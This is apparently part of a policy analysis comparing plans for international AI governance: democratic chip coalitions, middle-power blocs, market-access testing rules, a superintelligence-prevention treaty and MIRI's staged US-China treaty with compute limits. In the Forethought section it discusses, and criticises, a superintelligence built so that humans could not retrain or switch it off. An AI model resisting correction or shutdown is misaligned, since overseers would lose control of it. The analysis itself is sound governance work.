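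1. Each leading company would give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. They would check training methods as well as finished models, report incidents and verify that the company kept its safety promises. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that Anthropic was adopting this step immediately. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same.
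2. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He expected this to be considerably harder, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

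The lead therefore took on a new purpose, giving developers time for safety work. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also insisted a slowdown must not let China overtake the democracies. He wanted to keep restricting China's access to chips.

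A lead over China would let the democracies slow down for safety work without falling behind, but if China advances at the democracies' normal pace, the extra time cannot exceed the original lead. Suppose the lead is 12 months. If the democracies slow to half speed, China catches up after 24 months. The democracies will have made 12 months' worth of progress in that time, so they gain 12 extra months for safety work. If they slow only to three-quarters speed, China takes 48 months to catch up, but the gain is still 12 months.

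If chip controls hold China to three-quarters of the normal pace while the democracies move at half the normal pace, China takes 48 months to catch up and the democracies gain 24 extra months. Amodei's "year or two" therefore requires a lead of that length, controls that slow China down, or an agreement with China.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) returned to the domestic layer with proposed principles for AI legislation and an account of Anthropic's voluntary measures. Domestic rules should probably come first, since the United States cannot credibly ask other governments to adopt rules that it hasn't adopted itself.

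The six questions show where the three designs remain incomplete, with Amodei's taken from his 2026 essays.

| | Belfield | O'Keefe | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is in the core?** | The United States and its democratic allies | The United States and its democratic allies | Democracies with shared values |
| **What does it rest on?** | Chip access and inspection | Chip access, inspection and shared benefits | Chip access, common rules and mutual defence |
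| **What is phased?** | All four institutions | Export controls, which members may later formalise | Membership and, since September, the pace of AI |
| **What triggers the next stage?** | Experience with each stage, including a pilot project | Left open | Left open |
| **What do outsiders get?** | A route to chips through certification | Membership, for most states that accept the rules | Rising costs, and a chance to meet the standards |
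| **What happens on defection?** | Loss of new chips | Expulsion and loss of chips and models | No stated procedure |

### A country that wants a large data centre

Suppose a country outside the coalition wants a 1-gigawatt data centre. It would hold about a million H100-class chips and cost somewhere between $10 billion and $100 billion, on Belfield's estimates. In a mature version of his design, the country would go through these stages:

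1. It passes a law requiring developers to report very large training runs, assess their risks, protect their models and submit to independent tests.
2. It lets the International AI Agency monitor the site, and the agency certifies that the country meets the common standards.
3. Coalition companies deliver the chips, which members track after the sale. Some chips might also need a regularly renewed digital permit to keep working properly.
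4. The agency continues its checks. If the country breaks the rules, members withhold the next generation of chips and could stop renewing the permits. They can restore access once it complies.

Amodei's version would also require the country to adopt safeguards against AI-powered repression and help keep chips from the coalition's adversaries. A government that uses AI to monitor its critics might find inspection of the data centre much easier to accept than those safeguards.

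A country that met every safety requirement might still face limits on its computing power that have nothing to do with safety, and could reasonably resent them. The Washington research institute CNAS (2025) recommended that the United States keep building secure data centres with the UAE and Saudi Arabia while making sure that neither overtook it in compute. The abandoned AI Diffusion rule also set national limits and controlled where companies could store the weights of advanced models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

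If the country refuses the terms, it cannot buy the chips in large numbers. It could try to rent computing power abroad, although O'Keefe suggests extending the controls to large cloud services. It could also smuggle chips, use older ones, download a free model or turn to a Chinese supplier.

The quality of these alternatives limits how strict the coalition can be. If the data centre with coalition chips would be worth 100 units to the country, and its best alternative 30, the country would gain by accepting any rules that impose a burden of less than 70. If Chinese chips improved until the alternative was worth 80, that limit would fall to 20. Benefit-sharing could make up some of the difference, since 10 units of reliable aid would raise the limit by 10.

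The coalition's reliability also matters. After Trump's November remark about data centres abroad, a government might doubt that accepting permanent inspection would secure its supply of chips.

### Whether a lead makes AI safer

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT whose group works on AI safety, criticised the entente in 2024. He argued that companies were closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. In his view, if the democracies scaled up quickly, China would almost certainly do the same, and both would neglect safety to finish first. Tegmark called this a "suicide race" rather than an ordinary arms race, because an uncontrolled AGI would be a disaster for both sides, whoever built it.

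He proposed that governments encourage "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific goals, and forbid AGI until its developers can give numerical guarantees of safety, as jet engine makers do. He expected the United States and China each to adopt such standards for their own protection, then press the rest of the world to follow. This is a more optimistic view than the trust dilemma suggests, since neither side would need assurance about the other. It also doesn't solve the problem of a controllable tool that helps someone build an AGI.

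The dispute is largely about which disaster is more likely. Someone who expects developers to keep control of AGI, but fears that a dictatorship could use it to rule forever, might accept some risk to make sure that democracies build it first. Amodei argues that not building the technology could leave it to authoritarian powers. Belfield adds that a project with a clear lead has more time to spend on safety.

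However, a lead allows caution but does not guarantee it. American companies were ahead in September 2026, and Amodei still felt he had to ask them to slow down. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objects that Anthropic's race towards superintelligence encourages others to race too. Amodei has moved some way towards his critics. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes his view that efforts to control the pace cannot stop at Western democracies. Tegmark's criticism therefore applies most strongly to the 2024 plan, but it still applies to the 2026 plan if the companies fail to agree on limits.

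### Provoking the rival

A coalition that seeks a decisive lead may provoke the conflict it fears. Belfield recognises that a rival with no hope of winning the race could accept American dominance, negotiate, or threaten sabotage or force. He thinks an allied project would be less alarming than an American one because a president could not easily plan a surprise attack without the partners noticing. The partners would also need schedules and test results, and the project could show China edited versions of these.

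This could reassure China about secret training runs, but China would still learn little about how the coalition intended to use its lead. NATO's large membership, for example, has not reassured Russia.

Belfield also replies that China has no way to regain access to chips under current export controls, whereas the Secure Chips Agreement would restore access to any state that met the agency's standards. Yet he expects the agency to consist of American allies and exclude China. Unless the agency agreed to inspect and certify non-members, China would have no practical way to qualify.

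Beijing's suspicion extends to proposals for a slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times calling Amodei's September plan an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". Trump rejected the slowdown for the opposite reason, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The newspaper's commentary doesn't establish China's negotiating position, and the two governments agreed to talk about AI later that month. But China has a fair complaint if the democracies slow down while using chip controls to stop it from catching up. A more credible offer would relax some controls in return for inspection and limits on both sides.

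### Who counts as a democracy

The United States would have the most influence over which countries qualify for a coalition of democracies. So far, it has chosen AI partners largely for what they can contribute. Pax Silica, the framework it leads, includes the UAE and Qatar, neither of which is a democracy. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) celebrates Israel and Qatar joining within 48 hours of each other in January. That may be good diplomacy, but it suggests that the United States values capital and energy more than a consistent political test.

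One answer is to judge countries by what they do. O'Keefe would admit most states that follow the rules and doesn't settle whether they must be democracies. Amodei would start with democracies and later admit other countries that met the coalition's standards. Judging countries by their conduct avoids a general argument about political systems and gives excluded countries something specific to change.

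The standards could embarrass the founders, though. Amodei wants every member to have safeguards similar to those he proposes for the United States, including a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and an end to the government's bulk analysis of personal data bought from companies. He says American law still permits such analysis, so the United States, the leading member, would need to change its laws to qualify. If the coalition made an exception for it, other useful partners would ask for one too, much as India obtained an exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

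### How long chip controls will matter

All these designs would be much less effective if countries could buy comparable chips elsewhere. In 2024 Belfield thought that China was years, if not decades, from an independent supply and that smuggling was fairly insignificant. He pointed out that the existing supply chain had taken decades and trillions of dollars to build. O'Keefe was less certain and warned that China was trying to develop its own chip industry despite the controls.

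The evidence from 2026 is inconclusive. The United States has about five times China's computing capacity, according to the Korea Times' figures, though China's own chip output is hard to count. Amodei wrote in June that export controls had contributed greatly to the American lead and should become stricter, but his company benefits when Chinese competitors have fewer chips.

If Trump is right that China would replace American chips with its own, the coalition faces a trade-off. Strict controls slow China now, but they guarantee Chinese chipmakers a home market and give Beijing more reason to pay for new factories. Looser controls would keep some Chinese companies dependent on American chips, but would help them build stronger models. Controls on chipmaking machines might stay effective longer than controls on chips, since ASML's most advanced equipment is especially hard to copy.

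The coalition's power over other countries may also outlast its power over China, because Chinese factories would have to meet demand at home before they could supply many large data centres abroad. But a country that only wants to use AI can already download Chinese models and run them on a modest number of chips. The threat of exclusion works best on governments that want to train the most advanced systems themselves, and few outside the United States and China can afford to.

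China is the most important of these governments and the most likely to escape the controls. If the coalition wants to trade chips for Chinese restraint, it should make the offer while China still needs the chips. Amodei instead proposed in 2024 that it wait until the democracies had secured their lead.

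## A bloc of middle powers

A coalition that runs on American chips and models is only as dependable as the American government. Anthropic gave governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries access to Mythos, its most advanced model. Less than two weeks later, in June 2026, the US government directed the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. It also appeared to press OpenAI into limiting its newest model. It later lifted the restrictions on both companies. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), treats the episode as a reminder that much of the world has access to frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, only while Washington allows it.

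Episodes like this have drawn attention to a third bloc, made up of middle powers. These are states with economic or diplomatic weight that cannot individually match the United States or China in AI. According to Hindustan Times' *How to survive a predatory world order*, nobody agrees on exactly which states qualify, though perhaps ten or fifteen G20 members easily do.

Different proposals would have a bloc of middle powers build frontier models that neither superpower controls, bargain with the United States for access to its models, or restrain the development of superintelligence everywhere. These purposes conflict, because a government that needs American models will hesitate to threaten an embargo over them, and a bloc racing to the frontier will find it hard to ask others to stop.

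### Building frontier models together

In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, make a detailed case for middle powers to build advanced AI together. They call the potential members "bridge powers", countries with substantial talent, data and computing capacity that are too small to sustain frontier development alone. They leave the founders to decide the membership and total budget, although most of the hardware they count on is European.

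Their case starts from the risk of buying AI from the United States or China, since the supplier can copy a country's data, degrade the service or withhold the best versions. A country that holds back to avoid this risk may fall behind in productivity and military strength. Free models ease the problem for now, but the *Blueprint* predicts that security agencies will press companies to stop publishing models once they become dangerous enough.

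Pooling makes sense because training a model is a fixed cost. A country of 5 million people would pay as much to train one as a country of 500 million, whereas the cost of running it grows with the number of users. The *Blueprint* projects these costs, in billions of dollars:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leading training run** | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| **Leading computing cluster** | 3 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

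Split equally among ten members, the 2028 cluster would cost each about $2 billion. But a leading company may pay for several such projects in a year, and the *Blueprint* warns that its projection method has significant limits. Its notes list much higher forecasts, including Amodei's expectation that a single run would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026.

Other estimates of the full cost are far larger. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht, a Carnegie fellow, estimates about $500 billion over four years for a group of allied democracies. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) estimates that even an effort focused on industry and robotics would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national instruments could supply tens of billions. Rich middle powers could afford the difference, but they have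 not agreed on how to raise it. New EU borrowing would probably face a legal challenge, and changes to the EU's long-term budget need unanimity.

The gap in computing capacity is even larger. In October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 chips and China had 231,000, while the other G7 countries together had 79,000. The *Blueprint* relies on planned capacity to close some of this gap, chiefly five European "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. Half a million chips would increase the non-US G7 total about sevenfold. Even if each did the work of several H100s, they would fall well short of the tens of millions that Belfield thinks one training run could use by 2030.

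The gigafactories are also late. The European Commission opened the tender for up to seven sites only on 30 July 2026, and Brookings doesn't expect the first to operate until about mid-2028. Governments have offered up to €10 billion and hope to attract at least €20 billion from investors. By comparison, five American companies may spend more than $700 billion in 2026 alone.

The *Blueprint* is more persuasive about talent, though its main statistic is generous. Of the 100 most cited machine learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but that count includes people who now work for American companies and would need a reason to leave. Good salaries and a project they believed in might persuade some, and the *Blueprint* presents responsible development partly as a way to recruit them. It points out that Meta struggled to reach the frontier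 despite having plenty of chips and data, partly because it had too few leading researchers.

The claim that bridge powers can "feasibly produce frontier AI models" therefore depends on their building such models with fewer resources than the leading developers. The *Blueprint* suggests betting on new methods and cites DeepSeek and Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier at lower cost. It concedes that members would probably need significantly more investment to keep up afterwards. On these figures, it is plausible that members could reach the frontier once, but much less plausible that they could stay there. If the attempt failed, members would still have gained researchers, datasets and better public services, but they would remain dependent on other countries' frontier models.

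Even a successful bloc would depend on American chips. Japan's Noetra project, which has 44 corporate and institutional investors and is developing models for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors. Washington could attach conditions to the sale of these chips, so a bloc that wants independent models would have to avoid provoking the US government.

*Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, proposes a looser arrangement than the *Blueprint*. It names the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea as possible members. They would fund joint research into alternatives to today's methods, give one another access to their computing facilities, and share the benefits with poorer countries. The *Blueprint* envisages a few core facilities where leading researchers would work together under managers who could make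 decisions quickly. The club could begin with less agreement, since Canada, for example, could pay to use a gigafactory without joining a common laboratory.

A loose club might never produce anything, however. Brookings points out that Airbus had a company, a balance sheet and binding orders from customers, while Gaia-X, a European cloud project, had a standards association, little capital and nobody responsible for a product. It recommends starting with a small group of governments and firms around Noetra. The group would focus on hospitals, power grids, ports and other systems where buyers care who operates the software and under whose law. Cheap Chinese models already do much of what another general-purpose model would do, so this looks like a better use of limited money than trying to match the leading laboratories.

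### Bargaining for access

Forethought advises middle powers not to build frontier models, because they would find it very hard to catch up. Its plan is mainly for liberal democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and European countries. Their leverage would be that the United States needs their help to stay ahead of China.

In the first stage, members would keep as much economic and military power as they could while AI advanced. They would demand that their companies get AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, and that their armed forces get comparable access. In return, they could host secure data centres, invest in AI companies and support American foreign policy. The author thinks access alone might keep them prosperous, because AI creates value only when combined with factories, workers, expertise and suppliers, most of which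 are outside the United States.

To bargain with the United States, middle powers need an alternative, and the only one the author finds convincing is China. If the United States refused them access and China offered it, they would sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Later, they might demand "kill switches" that let them destroy American data centres if the United States broke the deal.

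The second stage covers the possibility that the United States becomes dominant anyway. Members would insist that it design superintelligence to refuse any order to crush other countries. The United States could still grow far richer than its allies, but it could not attack them or override their sovereignty.

The main problem, which the author acknowledges, is that the promise would bind only if Americans could not retrain the system, switch it off or build a stronger one without the restriction. That would mean permanently handing political and military power to an AI, which the United States might reasonably consider insane. Inspectors would also have to judge whether humans and other AIs together could ever overpower the system, which is closer to predicting a civil war than to checking software.

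The first stage has a better basis. Besides the Dutch and Taiwanese monopolies or near-monopolies, Brookings lists optics, measuring equipment, wafers and high-bandwidth memory among what the American industry buys from Europe, Japan and South Korea. This leverage is uneven, though. Canada and Britain have much less to withhold than Taiwan, and Taiwan would take a serious risk by threatening the country it relies on for protection. A bloc would need the holders of these technologies to use them for the other members' benefit.

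Washington's threat would also take effect faster than the suppliers'. Washington can end access to a model within days, while American companies would keep the chips they had if the suppliers stopped sending new ones. If American capacity would otherwise have doubled over the next year, the embargo would take that whole year to bring it to half the expected level. The suppliers' own industries would be without the best models throughout, so the suppliers would have to prepare substitutes before making the threat.

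Turning to China could also make conflict more likely, because it would convince Washington that its lead was disappearing. Kill switches might make the original deal credible, but they are riskier still, because a false alarm or a dispute over contract terms could turn into an attack on American territory.

### Four scenarios

The value of bargaining depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and colleagues build four scenarios by varying the speed of progress and the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives.

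- In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large. The United States has both the means and the motive to ration the best models. Some middle powers' best option may be a position in the supply chain, or some other form of interdependence, that makes Washington reluctant to cut them off.
- In Tiered Access, the name suggests a large gap but slower progress. A country's main concern would then be which tier it was in, and it would have more time to negotiate.
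- Transform or Die appears to combine fast progress with a small gap. Most countries could get good models, so success would depend on reorganising their economies quickly enough to use them.
- Adopt for Advantage appears to be the mildest case, with slower progress and a small gap. A country could gain simply by using AI better than its neighbours.

The study recommends controlling a chokepoint, gathering information and keeping options open, whichever scenario emerges. It finds chokepoints useful in almost every future, and most useful in those where AI threatens middle powers most. The scenarios also show a weakness in the case for building a shared frontier model, since the model would be hardest to build in Chokepoint World, where it would be worth most.

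Brookings disagrees about how to use the chokepoints. It says middle powers should not use them to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. It thinks even a careful joint effort might lead Washington to put conditions on chip sales, use its security relationships to discourage participation, or invoke its trade powers over semiconductors. Both positions can be partly right. American officials already know how important ASML's machines are, so a bloc might do best to agree privately on when it would withhold supplies and otherwise say little about it. But if the bloc could not credibly withhold anything, the agreement would leave its members where they were in June.

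### Restraint through market access

Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr want middle powers to use their markets to make AI safer. The middle powers they name are India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the EU. In a Project Syndicate commentary, summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), they propose that the bloc let companies sell AI there only if the companies test their models before release and submit to independent audits. The governments would also share testing facilities, fund safety institutes and monitor incidents together. They could agree on common red lines in time for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

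The countries on this list account for somewhat more than a quarter of the world's economic output and a similar share of its people. Suppose an American developer expected to earn $100 billion a year, including $30 billion from the bloc. If testing delayed its new model there by three months, it would lose at most $7.5 billion. Leaving would cost it $30 billion a year, so it would probably accept the tests. But it might reject a demand to stop developing superintelligence if it expected superintelligence to be worth far more than the bloc's market.

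Market access therefore looks strong enough to enforce testing but not a halt. It also mainly affects products on sale, so a company could still use an untested model for its own research, or supply it to the American armed forces, unless auditors could also examine its internal systems. Chinese open models would escape the rule too, since they have no seller to exclude. If the rule in practice fell mainly on American companies, Washington would treat it as a trade barrier.

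The Montreal Protocol's trade limits worked partly because importers could buy substitutes. An AI bloc that excluded a leading company would deprive its own hospitals and businesses of that company's models. Brookings accepts that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave, but calls regulation without independent capability "dependence management". Even a bloc that mainly wanted to restrain AI would benefit from some capacity to build its own models, even if they were only a tolerable fallback.

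Public purchasing would be an easier place to start. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year, or 13.6 percent of the EU's output. Spending 1 percent of that on AI would come to €20 billion, twice the public money on offer for the gigafactories. Brookings wants governments to commit part of this spending to trusted suppliers, and governments could also make safety tests a condition of those contracts. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a law with criteria other than price for buying cloud and AI services, but Brookings doubts that the draft would change many decisions. World trade rules limit discrimination against foreign suppliers but allow exceptions for security.

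### An agreement to prevent superintelligence

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a much harsher version, a binding treaty (available at asi-prevention.com) that could begin without either superpower. Leicht appears to mean this paper when he credits Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, with a plan for middle powers to confront an ally over superintelligence.

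The treaty would supplement a system of verification and would put pressure on states to join it:

1. Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services.
2. If a state crossed agreed red lines in AI research, members would impose penalties together, rising from tighter export controls to sanctions, broad embargoes and complete economic isolation.
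3. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

The treaty would take effect only once its members accounted for at least 20 percent of the world's output and 20 percent of its population, so that early signatories would not have to confront a superpower alone. As more states joined, those outside would lose more by being excluded. Eventually one superpower might join to isolate the other, which would then have to follow.

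Without India, the treaty would probably not reach its population threshold. The EU and Japan together produce slightly more than a fifth of the world's output but have only about 7 percent of its people. Adding Britain, Canada, Australia, South Korea, Indonesia, Brazil, Mexico, Turkey and South Africa would bring the population share to just under 19 percent. India alone has nearly 18 percent. ECFR describes India's approach to AI governance as light-touch, and India has signed the San Francisco Declaration.

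Even a coalition that met both thresholds would face two economies that together produce over two-fifths of world output. Isolating them could hurt the coalition's members more than the targets. MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt superintelligence, argues more generally that a partial coalition can enforce a ban if it controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access. Middle powers have the most important chip factories and chipmaking machines, but American companies design most of the chips and run the largest cloud services. The argument therefore supports a coalition that includes the United States much better than one that opposes it.

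The treaty's urgency comes from an earlier paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, which argues that once AI does most AI research, the country with the best system will also improve it fastest, so its lead can only grow until it can defeat everyone else. Waiting is extremely dangerous if that is right, but if research runs into other limits, or rivals can copy the leader's results, countries have more time and the case for drastic penalties is weaker.

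Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, sees no way the US government would let another country dictate its AI policy. He calls the paper an honest account of how much pressure this would take. The treaty's supporters concede that isolation may fail once a superpower thinks victory is close, and that "more extreme measures" may then be necessary. Together with the claim of self-defence, this makes a preventive attack part of the enforcement plan. The UN Charter recognises self-defence when an armed attack occurs, and a nuclear-armed state would be unlikely to accept that its research counted as one. The treaty might deter a government that still had doubts about superintelligence, but if a government was determined to build it, the last enforcement steps could start the war the bloc was meant to prevent.

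The proposals give very different answers to the six questions.

| | Blueprint | Forethought | LaForge and Orr | Superintelligence treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is in the core?** | Bridge powers, to be chosen | Democracies with influence over AI | India, Japan, Brazil, EU states and others | Any states that meet the thresholds |
| **What does it rest on?** | Pooled money, chips and talent | Supplies and support that the United States needs | Access to markets | Trade limits and threats |
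| **What is phased?** | Levels of participation | Access first, then limits on superintelligence | Standards, then red lines | Membership and penalties |
| **What triggers the next stage?** | Left open | Signs of American dominance | Partly a summit in 2027 | Size of membership, and breaches |
| **What do outsiders get?** | Possible research partnerships | No stated offer | Sales, if they pass the tests | Trade limits until they join |
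| **What happens on defection?** | Left open | A turn to China, or attacks on data centres | Loss of the market | Sanctions, isolation or force |

### How far coordination has got

At Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called on middle powers to act together. Nine months later Hindustan Times judged the response "distinctly patchy". Its best example of success is Greenland. When Trump threatened to invade the island and to put tariffs on countries that objected, European governments prepared trade measures of their own and financial markets reacted badly. Trump then dropped his demand for ownership. This shows that joint economic pressure can change American policy, although Washington would probably fight much harder to keep control of superintelligence than to acquire Greenland.

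Middle powers have discussed AI itself more than they have acted on it. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* describes a June meeting in Ottawa where one policy adviser said that "nothing would happen" if Carney called for a pause in AI development. The adviser took this as a reason to build a coalition with more bargaining power. That same week, Carney reportedly agreed at the G7 that the United States could lead a coalition on AI risks. LaForge and Orr report that more than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for closer coordination and an international AI agency, but an endorsement doesn't commit a government to exclude a company from its market.

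Research institutes have not settled on a single bloc either. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have agency?* (2026) draws on earlier cyber crises to argue that these countries are stronger together. Yet the institute's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four strategies, including specialising in one part of the supply chain and aligning with a superpower, both of which a country can do alone. Liu's *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (2026) prefers small partnerships built on complementary strengths.

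Brookings blames much of the delay on competition within the prospective bloc. European governments still argue over who will host the computers and whose companies will benefit, and Japan and South Korea have unresolved disputes over trust and technology transfer. Several other likely members have also signed the Pax Silica declaration, which gives them a reason to keep any third bloc compatible with the American group. Brookings recommends this, with middle powers working inside that group on supply chains and alongside it on models, data and public purchasing. This could protect some of their freedom of choice, but the result would be hard to present to China as neutral.

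### A calming influence or another racer

A third bloc could reduce tension between the other two by making domination harder. If middle powers had reliable access to advanced AI and kept some military strength, a lead in AI would give the United States or China less control over other countries, and whichever of the two was behind would have less reason to attack before it was too late. Forethought adds that middle powers could press both governments to slow reckless development, and that the world would not depend on a single political system continuing to work well. A third source of technology would also help poorer countries that now have to choose between American and Chinese AI.

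Forethought itself gives the best reply, which is that more centres of power could mean more wars, fiercer competition and greater difficulty in controlling weapons that favour the attacker. Another participant also makes the trust dilemma harder. In the earlier example, a state preferred restraint if it was more than 50 percent sure that its rival would hold back. If it is 70 percent sure of a single rival, it prefers restraint. But if a second rival is equally likely to hold back and decides independently, the chance that both will do so is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 percent. The state now prefers to race, if one racer is enough to make restraint by the others pointless.

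A group with a few percent of the world's computing capacity would not currently frighten either superpower into racing faster, but it would if it reached the frontier. The *Blueprint* urges rapid action before a "critical window" closes, and the same reasoning keeps the existing competitors racing. A bloc that concentrated on testing and purchasing would not add another competitor, and it could offer the United States and China technical standards that neither had imposed on the other.

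A middle-power project to build advanced AI could reduce the danger by announcing, before it trained any large models, a limit that it would observe if the United States and China did the same. It could then use its models to bargain for restraint. The *Blueprint* expects the models to be useful in future negotiations but proposes no such limit, while ECFR would address governance only after development has begun.

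## An agreement led by the United States and China that widens in stages

In November 2025 MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty that starts with the United States and China, which a coalition of middle powers could at best push towards restraint. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would halt advances in the most capable AI, rather than slow them, until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. The team admits that the political will for such a treaty does not exist and describes many of the draft's numbers as guesses.

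### What the treaty would restrict

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could act only when both agreed. A technical body would run inspections and keep the detailed rules up to date, and either country could veto its decisions. Its director could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Other countries could join the treaty without joining the Council, but they would have no vote on amendments. The Council could admit more members later.

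The limits on training depend on the total compute a developer uses.

| Training compute in FLOP | Rule |
|---|---|
| **Below 10²²** | No restriction |
| **10²² to 10²⁴, for a new model** | Advance report, approval by American and Chinese inspectors, and approved methods only |
| **Above 10²⁴, for a new model** | Ban, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| **Above 10²³, for further training of an existing model** | Ban, with the same possible exceptions |

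The ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, while South Korea begins extra scrutiny near 10²⁶, a hundred times higher. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the ban's threshold. People could keep using those models, since nobody can recall weights that a company has published. MIRI's team would prefer to limit what models can do, but no one can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the ban limits training compute instead.

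The treaty would also cover chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Owners would keep their chips, though some would have to move small clusters into larger data centres and use them remotely. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, where they could use cameras and power readings to check what the chips were doing. They could also require slow connections between chips, so that the chips could still run existing models but large training runs would be impractical. If no method gave enough assurance, operators would have to switch the chips off.

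The agreement's most controversial part restricts research. Scientists could not freely work on making general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, on spreading training across many sites, or on designing better AI chips. Work on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations. The paper estimates that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, perhaps a few hundred of them critical to the most advanced models. It says such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but it sees no other way to stop AI from improving through better methods alone.

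### Checking one training run

Suppose a company in a member country wants to train a new model on 1,000 H100s for three days, or 259,200 seconds. On the authors' assumptions, each chip performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so the total is:

1,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 259,200 ≈ 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP

1. The total is above 10²², so the company's government must report the run before it starts and give the technical body access to the code and data.
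2. An American and a Chinese inspector visit the site and check that the code uses only approved methods. Both must agree in writing.
3. During training, the technical body can examine copies of the unfinished model and pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities.
4. The company must stop well before the twelfth day, when the same chips would pass 10²⁴.

If the company spent the three days improving an existing model, the run would be illegal because it would pass the lower limit of 10²³ after about 28 hours.

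The draft sets no limit on the two inspectors' reasons for refusing approval, so in a trade dispute either the American or the Chinese inspector could hold up a harmless medical model from the other country. The technical body could reduce this risk by approving whole categories of safe training in advance, which the draft allows.

### Six stages

In an appendix, MIRI's team describes how governments might reach the full treaty in six stages. The team calls this a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation.

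1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration on responsible AI. They promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Both countries start tracking chips and pay for research on verification, while other governments join early talks.
2. Senior officials open secure lines of communication. Each year the two countries confidentially tell each other about their most consequential AI systems, including the location and capacity of data centres but not the models' weights. They also give notice of very large training runs. Other countries begin to volunteer similar information in a standard format.
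3. The two governments lead negotiations on the limits and test ways to check how chips are being used. More countries make safety commitments and invest in shared research facilities.
4. The full treaty takes effect, with its limits on training, chips and research.
5. Governments use the delay to work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. They also prepare for mass unemployment, misuse and concentrations of power.
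6. The world builds superintelligence with the solutions it has found.

By November 2026 the two governments had only begun the first stage. The incident channel they had announced belongs to the second stage.

The early stages avoid some of the dispute over who goes first that helped defeat the Baruch Plan, because both countries would disclose the same kinds of information at the same time. Some disclosures, such as those about data centres, would still be irreversible. The authors also count it as an advantage that concentrating chips in a few places makes them easier to disable.

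The first three stages would not slow AI down. The proposal includes them because governments are not ready for more, but it warns that delay will spread chips more widely and make the treaty harder to verify. It cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. If each stage took a year, a capability that needed 10²⁶ FLOP at the start would need only about 4 × 10²⁴ when the ban began.

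| | First three stages | Full treaty |
|---|---|---|
| **Who is in the core?** | The United States and China | The same two, on a Council that can grow |
| **What does it rest on?** | Declarations and shared information | Control of chips, inspection and the threat of force |
| **What is phased?** | Disclosure, then commitments | Registration of chips, with the largest sites first |
| **What triggers the next stage?** | Growing political will, with no set test | Perhaps years of success in alignment research |
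| **What do outsiders get?** | A chance to take part | Monitored cloud access, but almost no chips |
| **What happens on defection?** | No stated penalty | Sanctions, then possibly sabotage or force |

### Countries that stay out

The proposal says a halt "must extend to all countries" but does not expect every country to sign. It estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but enforced nothing elsewhere, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up. The proposal argues that the two superpowers together could persuade nearly every other country to join and hold back the rest.

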